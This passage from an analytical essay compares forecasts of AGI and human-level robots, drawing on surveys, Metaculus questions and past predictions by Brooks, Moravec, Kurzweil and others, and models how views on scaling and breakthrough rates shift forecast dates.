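In the same survey, the date for full automation of labour was 2098, 56 years after the 2042 date. The gap makes little sense if respondents took the definitions literally, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines, but the survey's definition requires only that someone could build them. According to Portfolio, the researchers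 who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps "task" made respondents think of work on a screen, while "occupation" made them think of nurses and electricians. If so, the 2042 date covers less physical work than its definition requires.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, avoids this problem by leaving out most physical work. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median date of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the typical panellist gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving would be later.

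On the website Metaculus, volunteers forecast when an AI system will pass certain tests. "Weakly general AI" must pass a version of the Turing test, work out what ambiguous sentences mean, do well on a school mathematics exam and explore an old video game. The "first general AI system" must pass a longer and harder Turing test, answer questions on many academic subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a detailed model car from instructions. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus listed August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system.

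*My AI Opinions*, one commentator's post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and forecasts a 25% chance of it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

| Forecast | Physical work required | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Assembling a model car | October 2032 |
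| *My AI Opinions* | None | 2034 |
| Müller and Bostrom, all groups | Whatever "most human professions" involve | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, every task | All of it | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Very little | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | All of it | 2098 |

None of these dates is for a human-level robot. They also don't get later as the definitions require more physical work, since the experts who could ignore most of it gave a later date than the researchers whose definition included all of it. Who answers and how the question is worded evidently affect the date as much as whether robots are included. Sarma and colleagues note that wording alone can shift an estimate by 10 to 15 years, even with the same definition. They add that people in the same organisation with similar training and the same data often disagree.

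### Why the Metaculus gap is not the cost of a body

The two Metaculus dates are about four years apart, and only the later one involves a robot. But the later question also has a harder Turing test, academic questions and programming problems, and its date depends on whichever test a system passes last. The gap therefore doesn't show how much longer forecasters expect robotics to take than screen work. If a system passed the last of the screen tests in 2031 and assembled the car in 2032, removing the car task would bring the date forward by only one year. If the system assembled the car first, removing that task would not change the date.

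The date for the weaker question could also be late because a system has to take the tests before the question can close, and people may not bother to make a new language model play an old video game. That delay would shrink the gap between the two dates without making robots any easier to build. The two questions also have different, though overlapping, groups of forecasters.

Adults can do much more with their hands than assemble one model car, so even a perfect measure of what that test adds would understate the difficulty of a robot butler. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts with a robotic test also fell from about 50 years away to about five by 2025. Language models drafted their report under the direction of human researchers. Forecasters evidently became more optimistic about general AI with a robotic component, but these figures don't show how much of the change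 came from robotics.

### Predictions by people who expected a new approach

Humphrys (1997), in *AI is possible .. but AI won't happen*, told a Cambridge symposium that AI needed "a long series of conceptual breakthroughs" and might take another one or two hundred years. His main prediction, that his audience wouldn't see full AI in their lifetimes, is still open. He also expected learning machines to leave the laboratory and become familiar to the public over the next thirty years, which they have. He thought these machines would be silent and animal-like, because he believed engineers had to reproduce animal abilities before human ones, but the learning machines people know best produce fluent language and have no body.

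He also argued that AI would stall because it needs a culture, and the planet has no room for millions of robots to develop one. Language models avoided this problem by learning from what people had already written. He was more accurate about cars, imagining that drunk people would one day ride home in self-driving ones. Waymo now sells such rides in several American cities, although people still help the cars remotely.

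Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, was equally sceptical in Robohub's *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (2014). He wrote that "whole new theories" of intelligence, embodiment and development would be needed first. He compared computing power to marble, which nobody can turn into a cathedral without a design. He also thought that even a robot with the right potential might not have time to develop it by 2029.

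Winfield's forecast has three years left to run and will probably be right about robots, but his reasons have held up less well. Engineers can copy a trained network, so a robot doesn't need a childhood of its own. He also wrote that applying what one has learned to completely different problems remained an elusive goal, but GPT-6 Astra has since made considerable progress on games it had never seen. If no robot matches an adult by the end of 2029, this won't show that new theories were necessary, because someone who thinks robots only lack data could have made the same prediction.

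Hawkins is harder to judge because he argued mainly about method. Twenty-two years after *On Intelligence*, software based on his theory has got as far as recognising objects, so progress with his method has at least been slow. Networks trained by back-propagation have learned to do far more in that time.

Brooks has kept the most careful record. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about robots, AI, cars and spaceflight, and he has marked them every year since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) concludes that they held up well and that, if anything, he was slightly too optimistic. In July or later that year, he marked two more of the robot predictions early, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

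| What Brooks predicted in 2018 | His date | His marking so far |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Correct: language models, in 2023 |
| A talking agent that remembers long-term context, in use | 2025 | Too optimistic |
| A laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home, steps included | Not before 2026 | No demonstration yet |
| A robot in use that carries parcels from the van to inside the front door | Not before 2028 | Correct, called early |
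| A robot that helps elderly people physically with several tasks | Not before 2028 | Correct, called early |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog | Not before 2048 | Open |

A stricter grader would score Brooks's predictions somewhat lower. Language models are deep learning, so they hardly count as the next big thing beyond it. The two predictions for 2028 remain open until the end of 2027. A "not before 2028" prediction is also easy to get right, because it is correct whether the robot arrives in 2028 or never. Brooks also scores his own predictions and decides which demonstrations count. Still, many people in 2018 thought he was too pessimistic, and he was right about household robots.

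He has also made predictions for the decade to 2036. He expects the dexterity of robots in use to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands. He also expects several candidates for a new kind of neural computation, but no clear winner.

### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

Moravec's forecast for hardware held up well, but his forecast for the robots of 2010 did not. In *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 article in Scientific American, he predicted that by 2010 robots as big as people, with about the mental abilities of a lizard, would be able to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. Robot vacuum cleaners were common by then, but they were small discs that did one chore. Taking out the rubbish was still hard enough in 2025 for Holson to include it among his challenges. Moravec also expected robots with human intellectual abilities by 2040, a forecast that can't be judged yet.

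The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that a $1,000 computer would match the human brain by 2019. He estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. A graphics card that cost about $1,000 in 2019 could do roughly 10¹⁴ low-precision operations a second, about 200 times fewer than his prediction required.

Kurzweil expects a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, his best-known date, and in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that one would. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5 took the program for the person 73% of the time. The bet requires two-hour conversations, so it remains open, but Kurzweil's prediction looks much better than it did in 2014. The prediction is about typed conversation, though the headlines Winfield was answering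 had turned it into one about robots.

Among these few forecasters, those who expected a new approach to be needed predicted robots better than they predicted language. This only weakly supports their theory, because robots could be late for lack of data, touch sensors or reliable hands. It more strongly supports the conclusion that forecasts of useful household robots tend to be too early, whoever makes them.

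### How the dispute changes a forecast

Someone who doubts scaling should expect human-level robots later than someone who trusts it, but how much later depends on several other beliefs. A simple formula can combine them:

- *p* is the probability that scaling present methods will suffice.
- *F* is the probability that it succeeds within *T* years, if it will suffice.
- *r* is the yearly rate at which researchers can expect the necessary breakthrough, if it won't.
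- *L* is the number of years needed to turn the breakthrough into a working robot.

The chance of a human-level robot within *T* years is then

*P*(*T*) = *p* · *F* + (1 − *p*) · (1 − e^(−*r*(*T* − *L*)))

The first term covers the case in which scaling works, and the second covers the case in which it doesn't and someone has to find a new idea. If the idea is found at a steady rate *r*, the chance that nobody has found it after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). The robot takes another *L* years to build, so someone has to find the idea within *T* − *L* years. If *T* is no longer than *L*, the second term is zero. So someone who gives scaling a 20% chance of working, and thinks it would take five years to build a robot from a new idea, can't consistently give more than a 20% chance to a human-level robot within five years.

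Suppose *T* is 20 years, *F* is 0.9 and *L* is 5 years. A rate of 0.05 means one breakthrough every 20 years on average, and the chance of getting one in the first 15 years is 53%. A forecaster who is undecided about scaling (*p* = 0.5) gets

*P* = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.53 ≈ 0.71

A sceptic with *p* = 0.2 gets 0.60. If the sceptic also thinks such breakthroughs come only once a century (*r* = 0.01), the answer falls to 0.29.

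| | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| *p* = 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

A supporter and a sceptic of scaling differ by only eight percentage points in the right-hand column, because the sceptic expects the missing idea soon anyway, but by 46 points in the left-hand column. The sceptic's forecast varies even more with the breakthrough rate, from 0.29 to 0.80, so the rate can matter more than the view on scaling. This would explain how some people in the Cybernews poll can insist that a breakthrough is necessary and still expect AGI within five years.

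The same calculation can give a date. Suppose scaling, if it suffices, also has a steady yearly chance of success, set so that it reaches 90% after 20 years. The wait until an even chance of a human-level robot is then:

| | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.5 | 18 years | 11 years |
| *p* = 0.2 | 52 years | 16 years |

Becoming more sceptical of scaling adds five years if breakthroughs are fairly frequent, and 34 years if they are rare.

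The value of 0.9 for *F* favours scaling, because scaling might eventually suffice but need so much robot data that it takes longer than 20 years. With *F* at 0.5 and *r* at 0.05, the undecided forecaster gets 0.51 and the sceptic gets 0.52. The sceptic is now slightly more optimistic because a new idea seems likely to come before enough data has been collected.

The formula also allows for only one breakthrough, whereas Humphrys expected a long series. If two are needed, one after the other, each at a rate of 0.05, the chance of getting both within 15 years is only 17%, and the sceptic's 0.60 falls to 0.32. That is almost as low as the result for a single breakthrough at a rate of 0.01. A critic who says only that something is missing therefore hasn't given enough information for a forecast, which also depends on how many breakthroughs are needed and how quickly they come.

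### What the breakthrough rate might be

Nobody can measure how quickly people will find an idea they don't yet have, but history gives some information about it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that if scaling reaches its limits, progress may need a sharp break from present methods, and that forecasts beyond such a break are "quite vacuous", which is a little too strong given the historical evidence.

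If the critics are right, nobody found the necessary idea in the 70 years after AI got its name in 1956. At a constant rate of 0.05 a year, the chance of going that long without finding it would be only 3%. At 0.01 a year, it would be 50%. The critics' account therefore seems to support the lower rate, and so the later dates.

But far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Suppose research effort has grown by 7% a year and the chance of a breakthrough is proportional to effort. The past 70 years would then amount to only 14 years of work at today's level. If the present rate is 0.05 a year, the chance of no breakthrough in that time would be about 49%, so the record is also compatible with the higher rate.

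More researchers may not help much if most of them are improving the same kind of network. Even those who look elsewhere may find that earlier researchers already tried the easier ideas. Funding different methods would help more, as would enough computing power to test them properly, since proposals such as Monty have never had a trial as large as RoboJEPA's. Tests on new chores could also show more exactly what current systems lack.

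Brooks's prediction for 2036 suggests that progress will be slow at first. If no breakthrough arrives in the next ten years and the rate is 0.05 after that, the sceptic's chance of a human-level robot within 20 years falls from 0.60 to 0.36. However, Brooks was writing about new kinds of neural computation, and the missing idea might be of another kind.

### AI that does research

The biggest change to the rate could come from AI itself. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. They generally expected AI agents to move from assisting with research to developing AI by themselves, but disagreed about what would happen next. Those at universities were more sceptical that progress would become explosive. In the Cybernews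 poll a year later, 26% thought that AI could already improve itself with little human help, while 35% thought this would take between three and 25 years.

If the rate stays at 0.01 for five years and AI then raises it to 0.05, the sceptic's probability of a human-level robot within 20 years rises from 0.29 to 0.52. If AI only speeds up the engineering, so that the delay *L* falls from five years to two, the probability rises only to 0.31, because someone must still find the idea first.

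So far, AI seems better at engineering than at judging ideas. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people still choosing the priorities. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general limit, and the models tested are no longer the best available. But the results do suggest that AI will help people test new ideas before it supplies them.

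Testing could still limit the pace. *My AI Opinions* calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in its forecast, because nobody knows what happens when AI supplies far more talent than there is computing power to use it. In robotics, physical testing is a further limit. If a group needs three months to design and program a new kind of robot controller and nine months to try it on real robots, AI that did the first part instantly would shorten the cycle only from 12 months to nine. Better simulators would help with the testing, but current ones are still unreliable for tasks in which objects touch.

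The formula treats *p* and *r* as separate, but AI's ability to do research connects them. Deutsch, for example, denies that systems trained on data can create new explanations. If he is right, such systems might run a researcher's experiments but couldn't supply the missing idea, so he has less reason to expect a much higher rate. Someone who thinks language models will soon do original research, but robots will never learn enough from demonstrations, should combine a low *p* for robots with a high *r*. That person would expect scaling to lead to human-level robots indirectly, by producing a program that discovers how to build them.
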